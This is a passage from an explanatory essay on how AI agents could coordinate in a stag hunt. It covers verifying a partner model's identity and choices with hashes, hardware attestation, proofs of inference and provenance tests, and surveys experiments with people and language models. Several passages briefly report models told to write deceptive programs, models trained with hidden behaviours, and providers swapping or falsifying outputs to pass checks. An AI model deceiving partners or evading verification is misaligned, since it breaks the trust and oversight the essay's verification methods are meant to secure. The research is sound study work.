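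Joint inspection goes further, because if representatives of both companies hear the result together in one room, each sees the other hear it and the result immediately becomes common knowledge. All the players must be present, though. Morris (2000), in *Faulty Communication*, found that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. Even when a joint announcement makes the result common knowledge, both players hunting hare is still an equilibrium.

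A binding commitment by one side makes those levels irrelevant. The regress arises only if both players adjust their actions to what they think the other believes. Once A has submitted always-stag and can't withdraw it, A's action no longer depends on A's beliefs, so a B who has read the script knows that A will play stag. A still has to expect B to read it, unless A goes first with the copying program described earlier, which never plays stag alone.

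Letting programs act on what they read without further deliberation doesn't stop the regress unless at least one program is also fixed in advance and open to its partner. The owners still choose the programs, and if they do so in secret in the mail game, each has the same reason as before to write a rule that waits for one more receipt. Duclaux and colleagues assume that the set of programs the players may submit in their program game is common knowledge.

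Under full transparency, the rules of the program game also guarantee that each program receives the other's text. Two owners who both submit DUPOC therefore know that their programs will read each other. Each program plays stag after proving that the other will, and neither has to confirm that it has read the other's text.

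## What can be proved cheaply about a learned model

The rules of a program game guarantee that the text a player reads is the program that makes the partner's move. A player given a file of weights has no such guarantee, and many owners won't hand over the file. In either case, the player needs evidence it can check without using up what it would gain from cooperation.

An owner could try to prove any of four claims:

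- *Identity*: which weights are running.
- *Context*: which system prompt, tools and sampling settings the model is using.
- *Provenance*: how the weights came about.
- *Choice*: what the model will do in this game.

A stag hunter needs only the last one, because the belief threshold concerns the partner's action. Nobody can read that action off the weights of a large model. But if the same model has already played the same game many times, a hunter who knows the partner's identity and context can use that record to predict its action.

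Suppose a model has played stag in 95 per cent of a long series of public hunts, always with the same prompt. The partner's owner promises to use this model and prompt, but the player thinks there is a probability $w$ that the owner will use something else, which will play hare. The chance of stag is then $0.95(1-w)$. This is at least 3/5 if $w$ is at most about 37 per cent, but reaches the 7/8 needed in Aumann's game only if $w$ is at most about 8 per cent. A proof that the owner is using the promised model and prompt brings $w$ close to zero. The player can then be about 95 per cent sure of stag, which is above both thresholds, without knowing why the model plays it.

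The record has to come from games like the one at hand, played when the model didn't detect that it was being tested. It also applies only to one exact set of weights, so an owner who fine-tunes the model every month has to build a new record each time.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the weights

A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. Changing a single weight changes the hash. Hashing takes little computation. At a gigabyte per second, a model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes 140 seconds. Two players who have each other's files can use hashes to confirm that the file each holds is the model with the good record.

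The hash of a model file doesn't show which file produces the answers. An owner can publish the hash of a model with a good record and run a different one, or run the right one during the inspection and swap it afterward. Closing this gap takes *attestation*, which is signed evidence from hardware, or a cryptographic proof, that a particular program or model is running.

### Attestation by secure hardware

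Some processors can run software in a sealed area of memory and sign a statement about what they loaded. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the hardware measures the software at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party checks the signature before relying on the machine. The processor encrypts the sealed memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds, so whoever runs the host can't read or alter the weights, the prompt or the answer.

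For a stag hunt, the measured software should contain the system prompt and sampling settings, check the hash of the weights before loading them, and send the model's answer straight to the game. The signature then covers both which model is running and the prompt and settings it runs with. To rule out a later swap, the player sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in its statement, so that an old statement can't be reused, and the software refuses all updates until the game is over.

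*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4 to 8 per cent loss in throughput from confidential inference on NVIDIA's H100 chips. The loss shrinks with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) adds a layer for whole-system attestation and finds that it causes no further slowdown.

A player who accepts such a signature has to trust the manufacturer. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that this means relying on the vendor's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping, and that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers, and a partner that keeps the machine on its own premises has physical access to it. This hardly matters in the running example, where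 a hare player gains nothing from a false pass. In Aumann's game, or against a rival, the partner may have a motive to cheat, so the players would do better to use a data centre that neither of them controls.

### Proving an answer without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* needs no special chip. The model's owner publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a kind of fingerprint that the owner can't later claim belongs to different weights. The owner then runs the model on a given input and produces a file proving that the committed weights gave this output. Anyone can check the file without learning anything else about the weights.

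Checking a result can take less computation than producing it. For example, suppose the owner claims that $C$ is the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$. Recomputing the product takes about $n^3$ multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether $Cr = A(Br)$, which takes about $3n^2$. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proofs of inference extend this idea to every layer of the model, and the checker works from the commitment instead of the matrices.

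*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime of about 2.1 billion. Remainders start again from zero at the prime, so a cheat could pass off a total that is wrong by exactly that amount. Solberg's system therefore also proves that no sum in the model gets that large.

These proofs let the owner carry out the rehearsal described earlier, so the player no longer needs the weights. The player sends the exact input of the game, and the owner returns "stag" or "hare" with a proof.

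The time needed to prove a model's output has fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion weights. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. The remaining figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The owner commits to the weights once, which takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72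 to 94 times as much computing per GPU as serving the model normally.

Solberg explains that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, the one the model scores highest after the given text. This matters little to a stag hunter, who needs only a one-word answer, but it would be a serious limitation for someone who wants to verify an essay.

Sable proves the computation of a whole reply. For Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, proving 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as computing them, and costs 6.4 cents. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds. Proving a text four times as long costs 28 cents. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

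Unlike FlashProve, Sable also checks the random numbers that the software uses to pick words. If a model plays stag in only 20 per cent of runs, an owner who can choose the random numbers needs five runs on average to find one that ends in stag, and can then give a valid proof of that run. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a number the player supplies.

Both proof systems apply to a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Ordinary inference rounds numbers, and the result depends on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips and workloads add in different orders, so the same weights can produce different words. The proof systems avoid this by replacing the model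 with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same top-scoring token at 86.3 per cent of positions. Some of the mismatches must be near-ties between words that mean the same, but a stag record compiled with the ordinary version doesn't automatically carry over. The owner should use the whole-number version both to build the record and to play.

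Song tries to prove the ordinary version instead, by checking a random sample of the computation and allowing for rounding. The commitment covers the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule as well as the weights, which is an advantage for a stag hunter. However, at the default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song chose these limits to catch a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model, but a stag hunter worries about a change to a single word. If a model reasons for 499 tokens and then answers "stag", and the owner changes only the answer, 105 random checks of the tokens would miss the change 81 per cent of the time.

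A proof of inference does not force a model's owner to follow the model's answer. The owner can prove that its model chose stag and then play hare. The proof guarantees the owner's move only if the owner has to follow the answer, for example because attested software passes it to the game.

### Running the model again

A player who already has the weights and the prompt can check an answer by repeating the computation, which takes about as much computing as the original run. *EigenAI* (2026) makes inference repeatable down to the last bit, so players can settle a dispute by checking whether two outputs are equal. *LLM-42* (2026) gets consistent output with less overhead. It generates words the fast way, checks them with a slower method that always adds numbers in the same order, and returns to the last matching word if the results differ.

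Other checks tolerate the rounding. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider send a compact summary of the model's internal numbers, which the checker compares with its own. In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) needs only the output. The checker runs a trusted copy with the same random numbers and counts how often the words disagree by more than rounding would explain. Within 300 tokens, it can detect that a provider has compressed the weights to four bits each, without extra work by the provider. A one-word answer is far too short for this count, so the player would have to ask for a longer reply or pool many games.

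*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a compromise between these checks and full proofs. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes 12 milliseconds, while an earlier zero-knowledge system takes 388 seconds to prove a run. The player doesn't need a copy of the weights, but each check reveals some of them and can miss a change outside the path.

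As Song remarks, someone who buys access to a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden prompt, and so cannot run most of these checks. The checks also work on answers already given, which is too late in a single stag hunt unless the partner's answer is binding and arrives before the player chooses. They are more useful for building the record, because they confirm that the named model played the games in it.

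### Proving ancestry and training

An owner might claim instead that its model descends from one with a good record. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test such claims from the weights. Reordering a network's internal units leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a tester can shuffle one model's units to make many equally plausible copies. If the two models were trained separately, the original should resemble the other model no more than the shuffled copies do. With 99 copies, the original would then be the closest match by chance in one test out of 100. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2-70B.

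Testers can also check whether one model descends from another without access to the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two models' answers to a modest number of varied prompts to see whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives an exact test, but it requires the original developer's training data and either a lot of text from the suspected descendant or retraining several models.

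These tests can expose a false claim of descent, but a true claim is weak evidence that the model will play stag. The 56 models in the AuditBench experiments all descend from the same Llama model, yet their trainers gave them 14 different hidden behaviours, so a descendant needs its own record. Shared ancestry is still useful evidence in a hunt with many partners, because related models are more likely to make the same choice, which raises the chance that all of them play stag.

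In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, a way to prove how a model was trained. The trainer saves snapshots of the weights and the data used between them, and a checker repeats some of the steps to see whether one snapshot leads to the next. Because different machines round numbers differently, the checker has to accept small mismatches, and other researchers soon exploited this to forge records with less work than real training takes. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed *proof-of-training-data*, which also tests whether a snapshot has memorized the data it was supposedly trained on most recently.

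*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs to tie a round of fine-tuning to a stated dataset and policy. Proving a complete training run of a large model still takes too much computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the owner commits to the finished model and proves only how it scores on a text that an auditor picks. For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the commitment takes about half an hour and the proof takes 131 seconds.

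A stag hunter has little use for a model's training history if it can get the other evidence. Even if it knew the training data perfectly, it would still have to guess how the model will play, whereas a record of play under a known prompt shows this directly. The training history matters mostly for a new model with no record, and even then it can only shift the player's opinion before the inspection.

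### Letting a short program make the choice

An owner can avoid most of these difficulties by taking the final move away from the model. The model may still negotiate, search the web and assess the partner. If it chooses the joint project, its owner loads a short program such as always-stag onto a secure machine, which attests that this program controls the move. The other player reads one line of code and checks one signature. The model's weights, prompt and training no longer matter, because its work ends before the move.

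The attestation studies above run entire language models in secure hardware, but the same kind of signature also works for a one-line script, which needs no GPU.

A program that always plays stag leaves its owner with 0 if the partner plays hare. Two owners who want protection can each load Howard's exact-copy program, which plays stag only with a copy of itself. If they download the same published file and compare hashes, stray spaces can't cause a mismatch. Each machine then sends the other a signed statement naming the file it runs, and plays hare if the statement it expects is missing or names a different file. The remaining danger is that a lost message leaves one machine playing stag alone. This happens in about 2 per cent of games if each statement independently has a 1 per cent chance of going missing.

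The arrangement works when a program can carry out stag by itself, for instance by releasing a payment, signing a contract or opening a database. It can't make a company's engineers work on a joint project for six months. If stag means sustained effort, the program secures only the first step, and the player must again predict what people or a model will do. A fixed program also can't react to news, so it will hunt stag even if its owner learns at the last minute that the project is impossible.

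One line of source code still depends on other software, such as the part that receives the partner's message. A malformed message could trigger a bug there and change the move. *Formal verification* can rule this out with a computer-checked proof that a program behaves as specified on every permitted input. Until recently, verifying a substantial program took years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, another company. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

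Nobody has to read those lines or trust the model that wrote them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a language model's mistakes do no harm here, because a small program that is itself verified rejects every invalid proof. But people do have to read the statement that the proof establishes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the machine, and that writing these has become the bottleneck. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the October proofs rule out crashes for 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a modelled RISC-V and Linux environment. Similarly, FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version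 and the running code all match.

In a stag hunt, the specification can be a single line, "whatever message arrives, the output is stag," and both owners can see that it is what they want. No comparable specification exists for a language model that is supposed to be cooperative in general.

### Which methods cost less than they gain

Suppose each point in the running example is worth $1, so mutual stag pays each player $5 and hare pays $3. The partner's owner has promised to use the model with the 95 per cent record, but the player estimates a 20 per cent chance of a swap to a model that plays hare. Without any proof, the chance that the partner plays stag is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the player hunts stag and averages $3.80.

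- If the player learns whether the recorded model is running, it plays stag with that model and hare otherwise. It averages 0.8 × $4.75 + 0.2 × $3 = $4.40, a gain of 60 cents.
- If it learns the partner's actual move, it averages 0.76 × $5 + 0.24 × $3 = $4.52, a gain of 72 cents.
- If every owner who would have kept the promise loads always-stag instead, the model's occasional hare disappears too. The player averages 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $3 = $4.60, a gain of 80 cents.
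- If it only rehearses the recorded model on the exact input, with the same random numbers, it still doesn't know whether that model will play. It averages $3.95, a gain of 15 cents.

The table compares these gains with the running costs. The costs are based on the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Solberg uses for Sable, with an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for an H100 and 10 cents an hour for a small secure machine without a GPU. The last column gives the smallest payoff from mutual stag at which the method's gain covers its running cost, with the other payoffs scaled in proportion.

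| Method | Cost per game | Gain at $5 for mutual stag | Smallest worthwhile payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash alone | almost nothing | none | never |
| Rehearsal by a player with the weights | 0.13 cents | 15 cents | 4 cents |
| Hardware attestation of the model | 0.01 cents | 60 cents | 0.1 cents |
| FlashProve, one-word answer | 0.6 cents | 72 cents, if the answer binds | 4 cents |
| Sable, 4,096-token reply | 6.4 cents | 72 cents, if the answer binds | 44 cents |
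| Attested always-stag, one minute | 0.2 cents | 80 cents | 1 cent |

Every method that establishes anything about the partner is cheap enough for a $5 hunt. Reading is worthwhile when the chance of stag exceeds half the cost of reading in points. By this rule, even a Sable proof is worthwhile for a player who knows nothing of the record and gives stag a 4 per cent chance.

In Aumann's game, the gains are 48 cents from proof of the partner's identity, 76 cents from proof of its actual move and 84 cents from proof that it always plays stag. Rehearsal without proof of identity gains nothing, because a player that has seen the recorded model choose stag is still only 80 per cent sure that its partner will do the same. It needs to be at least 7/8 (87.5 per cent) sure to choose stag itself, so it plays hare, as it would have done without the rehearsal.

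Set-up costs more than any of this. Committing a model to FlashProve takes only about $1.60 of computing, but somebody has to build the system around it. If that takes an engineer a week, at $5,000, hardware attestation recovers the cost only after more than 8,300 hunts in which mutual stag is worth $5 to the player, or after a single hunt in which it is worth about $42,000. In small hunts, software also has to do the reading, because a person paid $60 an hour who spends one minute reading always-stag costs $1, more than the 80 cents gained by reading it.

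## What people and language models do when they can see more of a partner

Even a perfect inspection helps only a player who would act on the result and would not have trusted a bare promise. How much inspection adds in practice therefore depends on how players respond to the evidence they already get. Economists have tested how people respond to promises, past actions and visible commitments. Tests of language models are newer, and few use a stag hunt.

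### Promises in two cities

Charness tested Aumann's claim that a promise to play stag is worthless, in a study with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. They played ten rounds against randomly chosen partners. In each pair, one player marked on a form which move they intended to play, and the other saw the form before both chose. Two stag players got 90 each, two hare players got 70 each, and a hare player whose partner played stag got 80. A lone stag player got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version, so stag had the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the partner would play stag was above 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8, respectively. The last version is Aumann's game with every payoff multiplied by ten.

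Senders promised stag 95 per cent of the time. Both players chose stag in 86 per cent of games, compared with 16 per cent when nobody could send a message, and the higher thresholds made no clear difference. Honesty alone doesn't explain why senders kept their word, because when Charness changed the payoffs to a prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate and only about one in ten of them did so.

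Promises raised cooperation much less when senders made them after choosing, and both players knew the order. Charness ran this version with 36 people and a threshold of 6/7. Both players chose stag in 38 per cent of games, compared with 88 per cent when the promise came first and 13 per cent without messages. Most senders still promised stag, but only 57 per cent of those who did had chosen it. This was below the threshold, so a receiver did better to play hare. Two of the six groups played stag almost throughout, while two soon settled on hare. Under the most cautious statistical test, the results were not significantly different from play without messages.

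The owner of a finished program is in the same position as these senders. In the experiment, the sender's choice was already on a sheet of paper in the same room. A receiver who could have looked at the sheet would not have needed to judge the promise.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, by Clark, Kay and Sefton, reports a similar experiment with 160 people in Manchester. Both players announced their intentions by computer before choosing. If both chose stag, they got 1,000 points each, and a player who chose stag alone got nothing. In one game, a hare player got 800 whatever the partner did. In the other, a hare player got 900 if the partner chose stag and 700 if the partner chose hare, and so had a motive to lie. Charness later used both sets of payoffs in Barcelona, where one player in each pair made a promise on paper. The table gives the share of games in which both players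 chose stag.

| | Manchester, no messages | Manchester, both announce by computer | Barcelona, one promises on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hare always pays 800** | 2% | 70% | 72% |
| **Hare pays 900 or 700** | 5.5% | 18.5% | 84% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. When both players announced stag, both then played it 137 times out of 148 in the first game but only 32 times out of 130 in the second. In the second game, messages raised the share of pairs with one stag player and one hare player from 27 to 47 per cent. The second game also has a slightly higher belief threshold, 7/8 instead of 4/5, but people played the two games similarly when they couldn't send messages.

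The Barcelona results contradict Aumann with the same payoffs. Charness suggests several possible reasons: two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, people may trust a written promise more than a typed one, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. The experiments don't show which reason is right, but they give a range for how much inspection could add. With the second set of payoffs, a perfect inspection that led every pair to stag would have raised the success rate by 16 percentage points in Barcelona and by more than 80 in Manchester.

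Clark, Kay and Sefton also tested a third game, in which a hare player did better if the partner played hare too, so nobody had a reason to promise stag falsely. When both players announced stag, they kept the agreement 18 times out of 25. But people announced stag only about half the time, and most pairs ended up with hare. Believable announcements help little if players don't make them, just as inspection helps little if both owners submit always-hare.

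An oath can make promises more believable without inspection. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before a coordination game with messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 per cent, senders told the truth more often, and receivers trusted them more.

### Seeing a partner's last move

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared the effect of hearing a partner's promise with that of seeing the partner's past move, which, unlike a promise, had consequences for the player who made it. In the stag hunt played at the University of Pittsburgh, two stag players got 70 each, a lone stag player got 10, and hare always paid 55, so the threshold for choosing stag was a 3/4 chance that the partner would choose it too. For each condition, three groups of 20 people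 played ten rounds, with a new partner each time. From the second round on, one player in each pair either received a promise from the partner or saw what the partner had done in the previous round against somebody else.

| | Played stag | Pairs making the same choice | Message or last move matched the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No information** | 61% | 51% | |
| **Message** | 84% | 84% | 89% |
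| **Last move** | 76% | 67% | 80% |

Messages did better than past moves on every measure, but with only three groups per condition, most of the differences aren't statistically significant. The exception is that pairs with messages made the same choice significantly more often than pairs with no information. Duffy and Feltovich had predicted that messages would work better than past moves in the stag hunt, because a hare player in their game gains nothing by lying. They predicted the reverse for the prisoner's dilemma, and there past moves did match the next move more often, 72 per cent of the time compared with 63 per cent for messages.

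Like an inspection, a past move gives evidence that the partner can't produce just by talking. But it shows what the partner did with a different person, for that round's payoff, and the partner can act differently next time. Seeing a past move is therefore more like watching a model play a test game than reading a program.

This evidence is weak by the accuracy formula given earlier. If a receiver had treated the last move as an inspection, the false pass rate would have been 39 per cent, the share of players about to play hare who had played stag in the round before. Of those about to play stag, 86 per cent had played it in the round before. At these rates and a threshold of 3/4, seeing a past stag justifies playing stag only if the receiver already thought the partner was at least 58 per cent likely to play it. Messages had almost the same false pass rate, 40 per cent, but passed 95 per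 cent of the true stag players, which lowers the required prior probability to 56 per cent.

People also often failed to act on the belief threshold once they had the evidence, although the calculations in earlier sections assume that players do. Receivers who saw that their partner had last played hare still played stag 56 per cent of the time. Those partners went on to play stag only 41 per cent of the time, so stag earned the receivers about 35 on average, when hare would have earned them 55. By contrast, only 13 per cent of receivers played stag after a message announcing hare.

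### Choices and commitments that others can see

Other experiments come closer to always-stag, a choice that the partner can see and the player can't take back. They use the *minimum-effort game*, a stag hunt for several players with more than two options. Each player chooses how much effort to make, and everyone's payoff depends on the lowest choice.

In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players talk and gradually commit to what they said they would do. In theory, this leads only to the best outcome. In the laboratory, it raised payoffs significantly and brought groups closer to the best outcome than several kinds of non-binding talk. A player who submits an always-stag script commits fully at once and gets 0 if the partner hasn't read it. Committing in steps should make the first move less frightening.

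In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, Deck and Nikiforakis (2012) let people watch each other's choices as they made them. When everyone could see everyone else, almost all groups reached the best outcome. Players who saw only their immediate neighbours in a notional circle did no better than groups that saw no one's choices. This is expected if one low choice spoils the result for everybody, since a player with two reliable neighbours still knows nothing about the rest of the circle.

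In these experiments people saw a partner's choice or commitment. Reading the instructions that will decide a partner's later move is harder, and early attempts to automate it did badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played at random. The organisers of a follow-up tournament gave entrants a built-in tool for simulating the opponent, so they no longer had to write their own.

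### Whether language models can predict a program from its code

Language models read code much better than those programs did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave models the code of each strategy and asked whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates, then ran the strategies to find the right answers. An owner who plans to submit always-stag needs to know much the same thing about its partner's program.

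The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, classified programs correctly 88.0 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced revealing names such as "Tit For Tat". Its accuracy fell only to 84.2 per cent when they also turned every other name in the code into a meaningless string, so it relied mostly on the code's logic rather than its names. Reasoning step by step helped all the models that didn't already do so, and Mistral Small, a small model, went from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code. Programs that make random choices were harder to classify.

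These scores count both the uncooperative programs that the model passes and the cooperative ones that it fails. Only the first kind of error can leave a player hunting stag alone. Suppose the model makes each error 12 per cent of the time. A pass then justifies playing stag in the running example if the player already thought there was at least a 17 per cent chance that the partner would play stag. In Aumann's game, the player must have started at 49 per cent or higher. With the error rate for scrambled code, these minimums rise to 22 and 57 per cent.

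That is good enough for many stag hunts, and stronger models have appeared since. The test also includes long, convoluted strategies that an owner who wants to cooperate would have no reason to submit. But a rival could pick the sort of program that models tend to misread, and an average over 239 strategies is weak evidence of how often that would work.

### Programs that language models write for each other

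Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program received its opponent's source code and played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or of a game about collecting coins on a grid. After each match, each model saw the other's program and wrote a new one, for ten versions in all. The researchers told some models to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

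Each program received its opponent's code, and the researchers traced which of the program's decisions that code affected. Later versions read their opponents' code much less than the first versions did. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models found that simple variants of tit for tat, which react only to the opponent's moves, did nearly as well as anything else. The models that wrote the programs still read their opponents' code, and a second language model judged that only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous version.

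So the authors did the reading instead of their programs, which gives less assurance. An author has seen the previous program but not the one it is about to meet, much as Duffy and Feltovich's players saw only a previous move. In a stag hunt played once, a program has no earlier moves to react to, so it can't use tit for tat. It has to read its partner's code or choose blindly.

Deception did little harm in these matches. Models told to deceive sometimes wrote programs meant to mislead, but they didn't score much higher than their opponents. When the researchers used the scores to simulate a changing population, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the models that simply maximised their score always won.

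Training agents that can see each other's policies is an older approach, with mixed results. Adrian Hutter's 2020 study used pairs of agents that learned by trial and error and could predict each other's play. They cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma when each also anticipated how the other would learn, but had much more trouble in the game of chicken, where the two players prefer different equilibria. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore overgeneralize when they cite the study as showing that such agents don't reach cooperative equilibria. Later work suggests that the starting point matters, since the neural networks described earlier, which received a measure of their similarity, generally cooperated only after special training beforehand.

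### Strategies written in plain language

Glass uses strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. In each match, one player reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 makes the decision by applying the first player's strategy to the second player's text. Matching each of nine strategies with every other and with itself produced 81 decisions.

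One strategy, Mirror, shares with a partner if and only if the partner would share with it. When Mirror meets its copy, its text allows both sharing and keeping, just as stag and hare are both consistent for two readers. DUPOC settles this with a proof, and the $\epsilon$-grounded Fair Bot does so with a random draw. Here the language model chose to share, and Mirror scored highest of the nine strategies.

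This suggests that two owners could each submit a sentence such as "play stag if the other player's text means that it will play stag with you" and expect a model to read it generously. Much depends on which model reads it, though. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions for both sides in Glass's tournament, but in a stag hunt each owner might use a different model. When Glass had two other models repeat the 81 decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it on 78. The two agreed with each other on 76. All the disagreements were over borderline cases, and plain wording would probably prevent most of them.

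Two well-meaning strategies can fail to cooperate even when each can read the other perfectly. One of the nine strategies refuses to share with anyone who is generous to selfish players. Another refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player. The two therefore don't share with each other, although both share with Mirror. The game also has an equilibrium in which every player always keeps everything, just as the stag hunt has one in which both players submit always-hare.

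The evidence from this game applies only partly to the stag hunt. In this game, a player always earns more in a single decision by keeping the money. Cooperation should be easier in the stag hunt, because playing hare against a partner who plays stag doesn't earn more than playing stag.

### What language models have seen in stag hunts

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave five language models very little information about a partner in a stag hunt. They told each model in the prompt that the other agent's decision-making was, for example, 70 per cent similar to the model's own, and that the other agent had the same information. They varied the figure from 0 to 100 per cent, ran each case ten times, and compared the results with those from a prompt that didn't mention similarity.

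High scores made little difference because the models already played stag at high rates without any score, but low scores made them play it less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted most strongly. It played stag less often at any score below 80 per cent than with no score, though still at least half the time even at 0 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model whose rate of playing stag both rose and fell as the score increased, and Kundu and colleagues have no game-theoretic explanation for this.

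The reaction to low scores is a little odd. Suppose a score of 30 per cent means that the partner makes the same choice 30 per cent of the time and otherwise decides independently. A model that plays stag is then at least as likely to have a partner who plays stag as it would be with a fully independent partner, so the score shouldn't make it more cautious. Perhaps the models assume that another AI agent will think as they do unless told otherwise, and a low score removes that assumption. If so, partial information could discourage cooperation in a stag hunt between models that would have cooperated without it.

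Other studies of language models in stag hunts show the models messages or past results. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, four models each broadcast one word before every round and can see all earlier messages and moves. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) also uses four players, with a message stage and a record of earlier rounds. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten agents get 20 each if all of them hunt stag, and an agent that hunts hare gets 12. The agents learn whether the hunt succeeded and how many chose hare. For stag to be worth choosing, an agent needs to be at least 60 per cent sure that all nine partners will hunt stag, as in the running example. If the partners choose independently, it needs to be about 94.5 per cent sure of each.

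A search of recent preprints found no study in which language models play a stag hunt with real access to a partner's code or weights, though the search was narrow and could have missed one. The existing tests each cover part of the question. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models read real code, but in games where a player can gain by defecting against a cooperator. Kundu and colleagues had models play a stag hunt in which they saw only a number that the researchers made up.

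A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give pairs of models the running example's payoffs, let one model read the other's program, and compare the results with those from a promise or no information. They would need to measure how often a model plays stag after reading a program that always plays stag. An owner who submits always-stag needs that figure to be at least 60 per cent in the running example, and nobody seems to have measured it.
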